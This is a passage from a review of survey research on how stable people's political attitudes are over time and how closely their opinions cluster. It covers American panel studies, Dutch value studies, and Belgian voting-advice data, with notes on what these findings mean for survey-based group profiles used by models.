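The theory has had mixed success in tests. If people waver because different considerations come to mind each time they are asked, then a question that spells out the main arguments should get steadier answers. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, compared such questions with versions that left the arguments out, and found only modest support for the prediction. In a later essay on his 1992 book, which set out the theory more fully, Zaller conceded that the theory overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

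Other evidence comes from finite mixture models, which divide a population into several types of people, each with its own pattern of answering, and estimate how common each type is. Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi used one in their study of Swiss views on pollution, in which unstable respondents looked ambivalent. Freeder and colleagues count the results as support for Converse and Zaller and against the measurement-error account. If vague wording caused all the instability, everyone's answers should vary by about the same amount, and there would be no need to divide people into types.

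### Who gives stable answers

Researchers had long tried to settle this question by comparing people who know a lot about politics with people who know little. Freeder and colleagues think this research measured the wrong kind of knowledge. They argue that knowing which positions belong to which side, or "what goes with what" in Converse's words, should stabilize opinions. Someone may know how many years a senator serves without knowing which party wants higher taxes on the rich.

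Some surveys ask people to place both themselves and the candidates or parties on the same policy scales. Freeder and colleagues counted people as knowing the sides on an issue if they placed the more liberal candidate or party to the left of the more conservative one in both interviews. Requiring two correct placements excludes many lucky guesses.

The first data came from 475 Americans interviewed in both 1972 and 1976. A four-question scale covered taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance, and aid to Black Americans and other minorities. As in earlier research, averaging the answers gave a more stable measure. The correlation over four years was 0.43 for a single question and 0.61 for the whole scale. General knowledge made little difference to stability, with a correlation of 0.57 in the least knowledgeable fifth and 0.67 in the most knowledgeable. But knowing where the candidates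 stood made a very large difference. In a British panel from 1992 to 1996, so did knowing where the parties stood.

| Issues placed correctly | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1972–76: share of people | 35% | 25% | 13% | 20% | 8% |
| US, 1972–76: correlation over time | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Britain, 1992–96: share of people | 10% | 8% | 15% | 21% | 46% |
| Britain, 1992–96: correlation over time | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

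Only 8% of the Americans placed the candidates correctly on all four issues, so the 0.88 depends on a few dozen people. The British figures are more convincing, because several hundred people placed the parties correctly every time. Across six four-question scales from the two countries, the average correlation was 0.34 for people who got every placement wrong and 0.82 for people who got them all right. In some panels, the correlation also rose sharply with general knowledge, from 0.43 in the lowest fifth to 0.81 in the highest in the British panel of 1992–96, and from 0.38 to 0.84 in an American panel from the same years. The small gap in the 1972–76 panel was therefore unusual.

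Correlations can mislead because they tend to be higher in groups whose opinions are more spread out, and people who know the parties' positions hold more extreme views. Freeder and colleagues therefore also checked whether people stayed on the same side of an issue. They pooled 48 questions and 6,256 people, and compared each person's answers across issues. A person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue if they knew where the parties or candidates stood on it. A general habit of answering surveys carefully can't explain this difference, since it would affect all of a person's answers.

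On most issues, people who knew their party's position but disagreed with it had unstable opinions. The exceptions were a few issues that need little technical knowledge, such as abortion, marijuana, women's rights, and busing children to desegregate schools. This pattern counts against the idea that opinions are more stable when people pay attention to an issue. Someone who follows the debate on health insurance may both know the parties' positions and read the question more carefully, but then knowledge should go with stability whether or not people agree with their own party.

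Many people may therefore adopt their party's position once they learn it, though Freeder and colleagues don't claim to know the direction of cause. People who care about an issue might also choose a party because of it. Either way, most people who know their party's position but disagree with it still have unstable opinions, so this knowledge seems to stabilize opinions more by tying them to the party's position than by making vague questions clearer.

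Averaging also helped some people much more than others. Adding more questions to a four-question scale barely improved the correlation for people who placed none of the candidates or parties correctly. Their estimated stability was still about 0.36 after a full correction for measurement error, which assumed that such error was the only source of noise. Freeder and colleagues infer that longer scales would not have helped these people. Their own analysis of the 25-question scale casts some doubt on this, because the correlation for the fifth of people with the least general knowledge rose from 0.22 for one question to 0.52 for all 25. Even with all 25 questions, though, the least knowledgeable were only about as stable as the most knowledgeable were on a single question (0.49).

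They summarize their objection to the 2008 results in an equation with three sources of noise:

$$y = t + u + v + pw$$

Here *y* is the answer, *t* is the true attitude, *u* is measurement error, and *v* is the randomness in which considerations come to mind. The noise from not knowing the sides is *w*, and *p* is 1 for people who lack this knowledge and 0 for everyone else. Averaging many questions can shrink *u*, *v* and *w*, so a scale that grows more stable as it gets longer fits all three accounts, not just measurement error.

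From these results, Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. They first counted everyone in the groups whose answers had a correlation of at least 0.70 over time, which gave 25 to 50% of the public, depending on the panel. Only 70 to 80% of people who know which side each party takes on a given issue agree with their own party, and excluding the rest lowers the estimate to 20 to 40%. In Britain, the share before this exclusion fell from about 60% in the mid-1990s to about 40% by the end of the decade, as the differences between the parties diminished.

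The range is only a rough indication. The 0.70 cut-off is a matter of judgment, and a correlation describes a group, so groups above and below the cut-off both include some people with firm opinions and some without. The scales also dealt mostly with economic policy. Because American parties have moved further apart, Freeder and colleagues expect that more people now know which party is on which side and therefore have stable opinions.

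### Dividing up the variation in an answer

A newer approach tries to measure how much of the variation in an attitude is lasting and how much is temporary. Nepaul and Stern (2026), in *A Dynamic Discrete Choice Approach to Attitude Stability and Constraint*, model several attitudes at once. Behind each answer they assume a position on a continuous range, which the survey never observes directly. It only shows which answer option the position falls into. For person *i*, attitude *j* and time *t*, the position is

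$$y^*_{ijt} = x_{it}\beta_j + \delta_{jt} + \sum_m \lambda_{jm} e_{im} + u_{ijt}$$

The first term covers characteristics that change slowly if at all, such as age and education. The second covers anything that moves everyone at once, such as a scandal. The third covers other permanent differences between people. The last is a temporary shock to one person's attitude, which can fade slowly and spill over to the person's other attitudes. *Variance decomposition* means calculating what share of the total variation each part contributes. In this approach, an attitude is stable if the slow-changing and permanent parts contribute a lot and the shocks fade quickly.

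In the US General Social Survey, these lasting parts explained 59.5% of the variation in party identification and 49.6% of the variation in whether people called themselves liberal or conservative. Views on immigrants and on military, welfare and environmental spending were less stable. The share of variation that came from volatile sources ranged from 65.7% for environmental spending to 81.9% for immigrants. The model also tests dynamic constraint by estimating how a shock to one attitude affects the others later. These effects were modest. Party identification had the most influence, mainly on whether people called themselves liberal or conservative.

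Nepaul and Stern studied five attitudes to politics itself, such as trust in members of parliament and the sense of a duty to vote, rather than positions on policy issues. Their British data covered 86,816 people, interviewed 5.5 times each on average between 2014 and 2019. They call all five attitudes stable because individual shocks lost half their strength in under five weeks. But the lasting parts explained only 37 to 49% of the variation, and about a third came from events that affected everyone. The lasting share for the American issue positions was 18 to 34%, which is not hugely lower, so stability is a matter of degree here.

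The most important limit for the dispute between Achen and his critics is that the shocks combine measurement error, changes in which considerations come to mind, and differences in how people use the answer options. Nepaul and Stern acknowledge that these are hard to separate. Their results show that answers about issues are mostly temporary, but can't show how temporary the opinions themselves are. Nepaul and Stern argue that even if every shock were a real change of mind, people would be worryingly easy to persuade.

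The model also assumes that a shock to one attitude takes time to affect another. If a news story changes someone's views on immigrants and welfare on the same day, the model will miss the connection. The American panels also interviewed people only about every two years. Their data can show that a shock had gone by the next interview, but the estimate that half of it fades within about a month comes largely from the mathematical form of the model.

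### Stable scales and unsettled answers

Researchers who attribute the instability to measurement error have shown that raw correlations make the public look less coherent than it is, and that many people have a lasting general outlook on broad areas of policy. Their critics have shown that the noise is much greater among some people than others, which faulty wording alone can't explain. Nobody has worked out how much of the noise comes from each source. Freeder and colleagues say a precise answer would require eliminating the other sources, which is hard to do.

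The stability of a scale doesn't show that a profile made up of single answers is stable. If members' scores on a 25-question economic scale correlate at 0.71 over four years, their general economic outlook is reasonably stable, and a model could aim to match it. But the profile's entry on health insurance, for example, comes from one question, and single questions on the same scale correlated at only about 0.35. A scale can also hide strong opinions. Freeder and colleagues found that people who didn't know the sides often took extreme positions on single questions, some very liberal and some very conservative, which made them look moderate on average. A model that matched their average score would give moderate answers even to questions on which they took extreme positions.

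The source of the noise also affects how a developer should read a group's percentages. Suppose 80 of 100 members firmly support a policy, 20 firmly oppose it, and everyone has a 15% chance of giving the wrong answer by mistake. The survey will show about 71% support. It will show the same if all 100 members are ambivalent and each has a 71% chance of thinking of a reason in favour when the interviewer asks. In a second interview, about 75% of the first group would repeat their answer, compared with 59% of the second, but overall support would stay at about 71% in both. For the first group, the developer should correct the figure to 80%, and a model that answers as a typical member should support the policy firmly. The second group's figure needs no such correction, because its members have no firm opinions for mistakes to obscure, and a typical member would see reasons on both sides.

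## Do people and groups keep the same values over the years?

A developer who trains a model on survey answers from 2020 hopes that those answers will still describe the group years later. Whether they do depends partly on whether people who change their answers stick with the new ones. If they do, views drift and the survey goes out of date. If they soon return to their usual answers, an old survey may be as good a guide to their views as a recent one.

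Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turn these possibilities into two models. In *active updating*, a person's answer *y* at time *t* is their previous answer plus the effect *v* of whatever has influenced them since:

$$y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + v_{it}$$

In *settled dispositions*, person *i* has a fixed baseline *U*, and influences move the answer away from it only for a while:

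$$y_{it} = U_i + v_{it}$$

A person can have a settled disposition without having a firm opinion. Converse's coin-tossers have a settled disposition because they are always equally likely to give either answer.

### What a third wave shows

Again, it takes three survey waves to tell lasting changes from temporary ones. Imagine 1,000 people who each say yes to a question 90% of the time, regardless of what they said before. Between the first and second waves, 90 people switch from yes to no, and another 90 switch from no to yes. In the third wave, 9 of the 90 who switched to no say no again, and 81 of the 90 who switched to yes say yes again. So half of the 180 switchers keep their new answer. The share would still be half with any other probability of saying yes, because people are as likely to move away from their usual answer as back to it.

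If instead 180 of the 1,000 really change their minds, and 18% of people change again before the third wave, about 148 of the 180 keep their new answer. Under settled dispositions, then, half of the switchers should keep their new answer, while under active updating most should, as long as lasting changes are fairly rare.

For items with more than two answers, Kiley and Vaisey estimate how well each earlier wave predicts the third:

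$$E(y_{i3}) = \alpha + \phi\beta y_{i2} + (1-\phi)\beta y_{i1}$$

Here *β* measures how predictable the third answer is overall, and *φ* is the weight on the more recent of the two earlier answers. If dispositions are settled, both earlier answers are equally informative and *φ* is 0.5. The more persistent changes are, the closer *φ* comes to 1.

### Four years of the General Social Survey

Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 items from the US General Social Survey, covering opinions, beliefs and habits such as going to church. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey interviewed three sets of adults three times each, about two years apart. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of active updating for 75 items (41%). The other 108 showed some, but for most items *φ* was between 0.5 and 0.6.

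One survey item was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two waves, and 147 of these kept the new answer in the third. If everyone's underlying view were settled and answers varied only by chance, about half of the 257, or 129, would have kept it. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that the remaining 18 or so, less than 1% of the sample, had changed their minds for good. That estimate should be about twice as high, because the 129 assumes that nobody changed permanently. If 37 people did, still under 2% of the sample, and half of the other 220 kept their new answer by chance, the total is 147. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, lasting change affected less than 1% of people on most items and no more than 5% on any. Doubling these figures gives less than 2% on most items and no more than 10% on any.

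Some of the items that did change were about things that had themselves changed. One was confidence in the executive branch of government, for which *φ* was 0.95 in the panel where the president changed between the first two waves, but only 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely within Barack Obama's presidency. Other people's expectations or physical objects can also make a change last, as when someone joins a church, switches party or buys a gun. All six items on gay rights also showed active updating, at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions on gay marriage. Most items on gender, race and civil liberties showed no active updating.

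Young adults changed more on some items, though not on most. For example, only people aged 30 or under showed evidence of lasting change in whether they described themselves as liberal or conservative.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the analysis with a method that compares each model with the answers from all three waves, not just the third. They analysed the same 183 items separately in each panel, giving 536 cases, which they describe as more than 500 questions. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the cases and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Active updating fitted better in all three panels for only three items: reading a newspaper, going to a bar, and having a gun at home. Splitting the data into smaller samples makes rare changes harder to detect, which may partly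 explain why settled dispositions did better than in the earlier study.

### Longer panels

Four years is a short time to look for lasting change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six panels from Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, some of which had followed people for decades. He added a third model, in which each person starts from their own baseline and moves steadily in one direction at their own pace. This model suits gradual change, such as the effects of becoming a parent, better than the active updating model does.

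| Study | Cases tested | Settled dispositions | Lasting change | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiley and Vaisey | 183 items | 41% | 59% | – |
| Vaisey and Kiley | 536 items by panel | 71% | 16% | 13% |
| Lersch | 428 items | 26% | 69% | 4% |

These percentages seem to conflict because they count the items on which researchers could detect *any* lasting change, which depends heavily on how many people a survey follows and for how long. The size of the changes is less disputed. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that people in Lersch's panels moved by an average of only 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. On a bell-shaped distribution, that would move someone from the middle of the population to a position above about 53% of it.

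Edelmann and colleagues therefore measured how much change matters, using 609 items from Lersch's panels and the General Social Survey. They divided the variation in answers into lasting differences between people, steady change within people during the panel, and fluctuation. Lasting differences typically accounted for 55 to 70% of the variation, steady change for 3 to 8%, and fluctuation for 22 to 37%. When fluctuation was excluded, change accounted for a median of 9.4% of the remaining variation across items, and 26% at most. Its share was close to zero for items on abortion, civil liberties and trust in other people.

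The share would probably be higher if the panels had lasted longer, since dropping each person's last interview usually lowered it. The method also assumes that people change at a steady rate, so if someone changed their mind for five years and then changed it back, the method counts that as fluctuation. Still, most of the differences between adults were there before the surveys began. *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, an August 2026 conference paper, reaches a similar result by testing predictions on a British panel. Allowing for systematic change did little to improve predictions of answers the statistical model had not seen.

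### Basic values

Opinions on abortion or trust in government are more specific than the values in many group profiles. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values, including security, benevolence and self-direction, which he regards as general guides to life. One might expect such general values to be more stable than specific opinions.

In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people through seven waves from 2008 to 2020. They measured nine of the ten values, most of them by averaging answers to several questions. The correlation between consecutive waves, one to three years apart, averaged 0.53, and the correlation over the full twelve years was 0.44. As in Converse's panel, the correlation fell little over the longer interval, so most of the instability was temporary. If we assume equal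 drift between waves, the reasoning used earlier for three interviews gives a reliability of about 0.55 and a correlation of about 0.80 between people's underlying values in 2008 and 2020. These rough figures suggest that people's values changed slowly and that their answers were noisy measures of them.

Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, but for a quarter of people it was below 0.47. The average is partly due to priorities that most Dutch people share. Almost everyone ranks benevolence above an exciting life, so two strangers' rankings would also be correlated.

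Values changed most among the youngest people. The average correlation between a person's two rankings was 0.48 for people born from 1980 onwards, compared with 0.64 for those born between 1946 and 1964. A German study, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, also found that values become more stable with age. Its participants were on average about 21 years old in 1990. For three broad groups of Schwartz's values, correlations between consecutive waves rose from 0.43–0.55 at the start of the study to 0.64–0.72 at the end.

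The Dutch sample probably makes people's values look somewhat too stable, because it includes only the roughly one quarter of original respondents who answered all seven times. These respondents were also older than the rest.

### How a group changes when its members don't

In the Dutch panel, younger generations cared more about pleasure and comfort than older ones, but no generation's average on this value changed over the twelve years. If that continues, the country will value pleasure and comfort more as older people die, even if no one changes their mind. Sociologists call this *generational replacement*.

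Generational replacement can reverse a group's majority view even if no individual changes their mind. For example, in a group of 1,000 adults, 30% of the oldest 250 and half of the other 750 support a proposal, so overall support is 45%. Twenty years later, the oldest 250 have died and 250 young adults have replaced them, 70% of whom support the proposal. If the other 750 have kept their views, support is now 55%.

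Public support for both legal marijuana and gay marriage rose considerably in the United States, but in Kiley and Vaisey's panel data, lasting changes in individuals' views were far more common on gay marriage than on marijuana. They infer that many people changed their minds about gay marriage, while public opinion on marijuana shifted mainly because younger generations replaced older ones.

Researchers don't always agree on which differences in values are due to generation rather than age. In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu used the same Dutch panel as Leijen and colleagues, with 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, and found few differences between generations. If young people value pleasure because of their age, and will value it less as they grow older, the country's average won't change as younger generations replace older ones.

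Most groups can also change much faster than a population does through births and deaths, because people join and leave. Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, studied this on Reddit, using 5.1 billion comments from 2005 to 2018. They placed about 10,000 communities on a left–right scale according to which users commented in them, ignoring the content of the comments. Political activity on Reddit became much more polarized around the 2016 US presidential election, but few individual users had moved towards the extremes. New users, and existing users who had just begun to discuss politics, accounted for a disproportionate share of the shift. The study measures where people comment, not what they believe, but it shows that an online community can have quite different participants within a year or two. CommunityBench combines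 Reddit material from almost five years, which is long enough for such turnover.

People can also move between groups by changing how they describe themselves. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* found that conservatives' health worsened relative to liberals' between two waves of a panel. Half of the growth in the gap came from people who switched between calling themselves liberal and conservative. A group's average values could likewise change because different people now belong to it.

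### American groups from 2008 to 2024

Jessee (2026), in *Americans' ideological differences have decreased by race, increased by education*, shows how far group averages can move in sixteen years. He used surveys of more than 250,000 people from each presidential election year from 2008 to 2024. He estimated each person's position on a liberal-to-conservative scale from their answers to 132 policy questions. The scale has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all years. Some questions appeared in several years, which made the positions comparable over time.

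In 2008, Black respondents were by far the most liberal racial group, with an average of −0.59. By 2024 their average was −0.16, slightly more conservative than the Asian average. The gap between Black and white respondents fell from 0.62 to 0.27. Hispanic respondents also became more conservative, by just over a quarter of a standard deviation.

Differences by education grew over the same period. In 2008, people with a bachelor's degree had views similar to those of people with no more than a high school education, although people with graduate degrees were already much more liberal. By 2024, the gap between high school and college graduates was larger than the gap between Black and white respondents. The education gap had widened within every racial group, most of all among white people. White respondents' average rose only from about 0.03 to 0.11, even though those with no college education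 had become considerably more conservative.

Jessee's surveys questioned different people each year, so they can't show whether individuals changed their minds. But replacement alone probably doesn't explain the shift among Black respondents. If 30% of Black adults were replaced between 2008 and 2024, the newcomers would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations more conservative than the people they replaced to move the average by 0.43. That is more than twice the gap between Black and white respondents in 2008. Many people who were adults throughout the period probably moved to the right as well, unless the survey company's online volunteers came to represent Black Americans differently.

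This contradicts the evidence for settled dispositions less than it may seem to. Kiley and Vaisey look for people who change relative to others, and they acknowledge that their test misses shifts that move everyone in the same direction. Such a shift could be small for each person and still matter a great deal for a profile made up of averages.

### How long a profile lasts

A group value profile therefore needs a date and a record of who counted as a member at the time. A model trained on the 2008 answers would still present Black Americans as the most liberal racial group. Combining all five surveys to get a larger sample would give averages that are too conservative for 2008 and too liberal for 2024.

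What groups disagree about can change, as well as how much they disagree. *Public opinion trends in American society* reports that in the 1970s, Republicans and Democrats clearly differed in their confidence in only two kinds of institution, major companies and organized labour. Today Democrats have more confidence in science, medicine, education and the press, and Republicans have more in the military, organized religion and the Supreme Court. A profile of either party from the 1970s would be a poor guide to how its views on these institutions differ from the other party's today.

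The entries in a profile also go out of date at different speeds. Those on civil liberties, where few adults permanently change their views, may need updating only as generations replace each other. Those on confidence in the government may need updating after the next election. In an online forum's profile, even an entry for a settled opinion can go out of date quickly if the people who hold that opinion leave.

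## Has constraint grown, and does it differ between countries?

Converse measured weak constraint in 1958, when the two American parties disagreed about less than they do now. His theory is that people learn from politicians which opinions go together. If so, constraint should be stronger when and where politicians offer clearer packages of opinions. Republicans and Democrats in Congress have been moving apart since the early 1970s, so the United States is a good place to look for growth in constraint.

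### Opinions and party labels, 1972 to 2004

Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, distinguished two trends that are easy to confuse. *Issue partisanship* is the correlation between a person's opinion on an issue and their party. *Issue alignment* is the correlation between their opinions on two issues. They used 47 questions that the American National Election Studies had asked at least three times, with data from 1972 to 2004, and coded the answers from liberal to conservative. For each year, they calculated how each question correlated with party identification and with the other questions. They then estimated a trend for each correlation:

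$$r_{it} = a_i + b_i t + e_{it}$$

Here *a* is the value of correlation *i* in a base year, *b* is its change per decade, and *e* is the deviation from the straight line. Because each correlation has its own line, the analysis could use a question even if the survey had asked it in only a few years.

| Correlation between | Average level | Change per decade |
|---|---|---|
| an opinion and party identification | 0.17 | +0.05 |
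| an opinion and calling oneself liberal or conservative | 0.22 | +0.04 |
| two opinions | 0.15 | +0.02 |

All three were low. A correlation of 0.17 means that party accounts for only about 3% of the variation in people's answers. Over the 32 years, the correlation between opinions and party rose by about 0.16, but the correlation among opinions rose by only about 0.06. Opinions on moral issues such as abortion and gay rights were almost unrelated to party in the early 1970s, but their correlation with party rose fastest, by 0.08 a decade. They didn't become linked to opinions on other subjects any faster than opinions on other issues did.

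Baldassarri and Gelman concluded that most voters had kept their opinions and changed their party labels. As the parties grew more distinct, voters with mostly liberal views could more easily tell that they belonged with the Democrats. But the figures are also consistent with some voters adopting their party's positions. The part of the correlation between two opinions that runs through party is the product of their correlations with party. Each opinion's correlation with party rose from roughly 0.11 to 0.27, which by itself would add about 0.06 (0.27² − 0.11²) to the correlation between two opinions, close to the rise Baldassarri and Gelman found. If voters had only changed labels, the correlation between opinions would not have risen.

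Party was still a poor guide to a person's whole set of opinions. In 2004, 40% of respondents identified with the Republicans or leaned towards them. But only 6% of respondents were Republicans who called themselves conservative, opposed abortion at least in part, and held conservative views on affirmative action and health insurance. A Republican profile with those four entries would therefore have fitted about 15% of Republicans, and the equivalent liberal profile little more than 10% of Democrats.

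The trends also differed between groups of Americans. People interested in politics had more closely connected opinions than others, and this gap grew on civil rights and moral issues. The richest third of Americans also became more consistent on these issues, while the poorest third became moderately more consistent on moral issues but not on civil rights. College-educated people were more consistent throughout, by about the same margin. Opinions within economic policy and within civil rights became more closely linked among Republican voters and less closely linked among Democratic voters, whose opinions on moral issues became slightly more consistent. Opinions in one area did not become a better guide to opinions in another among either party's voters.

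### The rise after 2004

The sociologists Austin Kozlowski and James Murphy extended the analysis to 2016 and found that opinions had begun to align with each other too. Kozlowski said in a podcast interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank (*The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, 2019), that the correlations between opinions had if anything fallen in 2008, then increased most in 2012. Donald Trump's candidacy therefore can't have started the rise. Economic and civil rights issues contributed most to it, whereas moral issues had been more important before 2004. The rise also occurred among people without a college education and people with little interest in politics.

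Hare (2021), in *Constrained Citizens?*, used a different method to study 24,059 respondents to the same series of surveys between 1980 and 2016. He analysed fifteen items and assumed that each person *i* has a position *θ* on a single line from liberal to conservative. If an item *j* has two answers, the probability that the person gives the liberal one in year *t* is

$$P = \Phi(\alpha_{jt} - \beta_{jt}\theta_i)$$

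Φ converts the number in brackets into a probability using the bell curve. The value of *α* reflects how popular the liberal answer is. *β* measures how strongly the answer depends on the person's general position, so a rise in *β* means more constraint. For example, if *α* is 0, a liberal at −1 and a conservative at +1 give the liberal answer with probabilities of 58% and 42% when *β* is 0.2, and 84% and 16% when *β* is 1.

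Letting *α* change as well separates a general shift in opinion from a change in constraint. In 1988, for example, only people far to the left were likely to strongly favour laws against job discrimination towards gay people, but by 2016 centrists and many conservatives favoured them.

None of the fifteen items became less closely tied to the general dimension. For abortion, *β* was close to zero throughout the 1980s, but by 2016 it was about as high as for defence spending. It also rose for gun control, health insurance, immigration and the choice between jobs and the environment. The older disputes over jobs and welfare remained tied to the general dimension. Political scientists call this *conflict extension*, because new disagreements are added to the old ones instead of replacing them.

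Hare found a similar change in more general values, which are closer to what most group profiles contain. He divided each year's respondents into thirds by their political involvement and knowledge. In the middle third, the correlation between people's general position and their belief in traditional morality rose from 0.18 in 1988 to 0.65 in 2016.

Nearly all the growth in constraint occurred among people who could correctly say which party was more conservative. This fits the finding by Freeder and colleagues that people who know where the parties stand have more stable opinions. Many more people also came to know where the parties stand. In the least politically engaged third, the share who placed the parties correctly rose from 21% in 1980 to 62% in 2016.

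Abramowitz (2021), in *Peak Polarization?*, found that the correlation between party and calling oneself liberal or conservative rose from 0.36 in 1984 to 0.68 in 2020. Over the same period, the correlations of both with opinions on social welfare rose from 0.14–0.24 to 0.52–0.56. Abramowitz gave people who hadn't thought about an issue the middle position on it. Leaving them out would have made the public look more consistent.

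He also combined the 2020 survey's questions into six scales, on social welfare, race, immigration, cultural issues, gun control and climate change. The correlations between them ranged from 0.48 for guns and cultural issues to 0.76 for race and welfare. These figures are much higher than Baldassarri and Gelman's average of 0.15, partly because scales correlate more strongly than single questions do. For example, if each scale averages six questions that correlate with each other at 0.4, and questions from different scales correlate at 0.3, the scales will correlate at 0.6. Abramowitz also left out issues on which the parties did not clearly differ, such as trade and tariffs. Americans' opinions are probably more closely correlated on the issues he kept than they are in general.

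Response-item networks show the change. They plot each possible answer, such as strong support for guaranteed jobs, as a point, and answers that the same people tend to choose lie close together. In 2000, the answers to five questions on public services, health insurance, guaranteed jobs, aid to Black Americans and abortion formed a shapeless cluster. By 2020, they lay along a single line from left to right.

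Correlations could also have risen because people began to answer more reliably, even if their underlying opinions were no more closely connected. That is unlikely to be the main reason, because Freeze and Montgomery found surprisingly stable preferences in both the 1970s and the 2010s.

### Are surveys reaching different people?

The political scientist Nathan Kalmoe has raised a more serious objection. He argues that surveys increasingly overrepresent the most ideological and politically sophisticated people. If so, constraint could rise in the surveys without rising in the public. *One-dimensional, multidimensional, or non-dimensional?* (Mongrain and Walgrave, 2026) includes this objection in its review of the debate.

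Suppose two opinions correlate at 0.35 among politically engaged people and at 0.10 among everyone else. If the engaged share of a survey rises from 40% to 60%, the overall correlation rises from about 0.20 to about 0.25, even though nobody's opinions have changed. An effect of this size could account for much of the modest rise before 2004.

Surveying more engaged people could hardly account for the difference between 1984 and 2020. It could produce correlations above 0.5 on its own only if engaged people already had correlations that high in 1984, when the average was around 0.2. Hare also found growing constraint within the most engaged third.

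Kalmoe's objection is more damaging to the claim that the least engaged are catching up. Hare found that on several issues the least engaged were about as consistent in 2016 as the most engaged had been in the 1980s and 1990s. But he divided respondents into thirds by engagement separately for each year. If the least interested people increasingly refused to take part in the survey, the bottom third in 2016 would be more engaged than the bottom third in 1980, and some of the apparent rise in consistency would come from their absence.

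### Six million questionnaires in Belgium

Americans choose between two parties that disagree on most issues, but most democracies have more parties, which often govern together. Mongrain and Walgrave studied one such democracy, Belgium, using an online tool that tells people which party they agree with most. Before the June 2024 elections, the tool offered twelve questionnaires for different regions, language groups and levels of government. Users completed them more than six million times, in a country of about twelve million people. Each questionnaire had 25 to 35 statements, such as "Belgium must leave NATO", which users could agree with, disagree with or skip. The leaders of thirteen parties responded to the same statements, so the study avoids the differences in wording that weakened Converse's comparison.

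The two most popular questionnaires covered all levels of government. One was in Dutch, with over 3.5 million sessions, and the other in French, with over 920,000.

| | Dutch: users | Dutch: leaders | French: users | French: leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation, ignoring signs | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Pairs of statements at 0.2 or above | 25% | 63% | 31% | 76% |
| Pairs of statements at 0.4 or above | 4% | 36% | 4% | 48% |

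The users' correlations are even weaker than they look, because Mongrain and Walgrave used *tetrachoric* correlations, which estimate how closely two opinions would correlate if people could answer on a continuous scale instead of just agreeing or disagreeing. When users split evenly on both statements, a tetrachoric correlation of 0.15 corresponds to an ordinary one of about 0.10. We could then use a user's answer to one statement to guess their answer to another correctly about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But each answer contains some error, which lowers the correlations. If error made up half of the variation in the underlying scores, the correlation between users' real opinions would be about 0.30.

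The leaders' averages, however, are poor evidence that leaders are more consistent. Only seven leaders answered the Dutch questionnaire and six the French one, and with so few people, answers often correlate by chance. If seven people answered at random, the average correlation, ignoring signs, would also be about 0.34, and with six it would be slightly higher. With millions of users, chance adds almost nothing to the average.

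The pattern of which statements went together is better evidence. Pairs of statements that were closely related among the leaders tended to be more closely related among users too. The match between the two sets of correlations was 0.50 for the Dutch questionnaire and 0.64 for the French. Random answers from the leaders would have produced no such match, so their answers must have had some structure, which the public partly shared. Mongrain and Walgrave also report very similar patterns from Ireland, where 34 party leaders and independent candidates took part. With that many people, random answers would produce an average absolute correlation of only about 0.14.

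Answers could correlate weakly across all subjects and still follow several separate dimensions, such as an economic and a cultural one. Mongrain and Walgrave looked for these using factor analysis, which searches for a few underlying positions that could explain the correlations. Different methods suggested between two and eight dimensions. In the two main questionnaires, four dimensions together explained about 32% of the variation in answers, and none explained as much as 15%. Some combined statements that had no obvious connection. A model that sorted the left–right statements into an economic and a cultural group in advance fitted the answers badly. Mongrain and Walgrave conclude that Belgian public opinion is best described as having no dimensions.

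Immigration was the main exception. Views on immigration and integration were the most closely connected in nine of the twelve questionnaires. In the main Dutch questionnaire, opposition to recognizing new mosques had the highest average correlation with all the other statements, at 0.26. A statement about ending television broadcasts of Catholic Mass had the lowest, at 0.06. Converse had also found his strongest link between two questions about Black Americans. In both cases, the questions concerned a group that people could easily picture.

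Correlations were also stronger between statements that users cared about. Most questionnaires let users mark these statements, and for pairs that a user had marked, the correlations came close to those of the leaders. This resembles the stronger constraint within Converse's issue publics. But users didn't mark statements often, and giving more weight to users who did revealed no stronger structure overall.

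### What self-selection does to the result

The Belgian users chose to take part, and people who use such tools tend to be more interested in politics than average. They also wanted useful voting advice, which gave them a reason to think about their answers. Both factors should make their opinions look more connected than those of the whole population. This strengthens the Belgian evidence that constraint is low, although the same bias weakens the American evidence that constraint has grown. The bias in the Belgian sample is probably not extreme, since 62% of adults in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region, said in a survey that they had used the tool.

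Mongrain and Walgrave suggest that the enormous number of sessions makes up for knowing nothing else about the users. That many sessions removes nearly all random error, but more answers from the same kinds of people cannot correct a bias in who takes part. The data also cannot show whether constraint is higher among particular groups, such as educated users.

Some people also completed a questionnaire more than once, perhaps to see what would happen if they answered differently. Careless clicking would weaken the correlations, while imitating a party's supporters would strengthen them. Mongrain and Walgrave excluded unusually fast and slow sessions, which should have removed much of the careless clicking but not the imitation.

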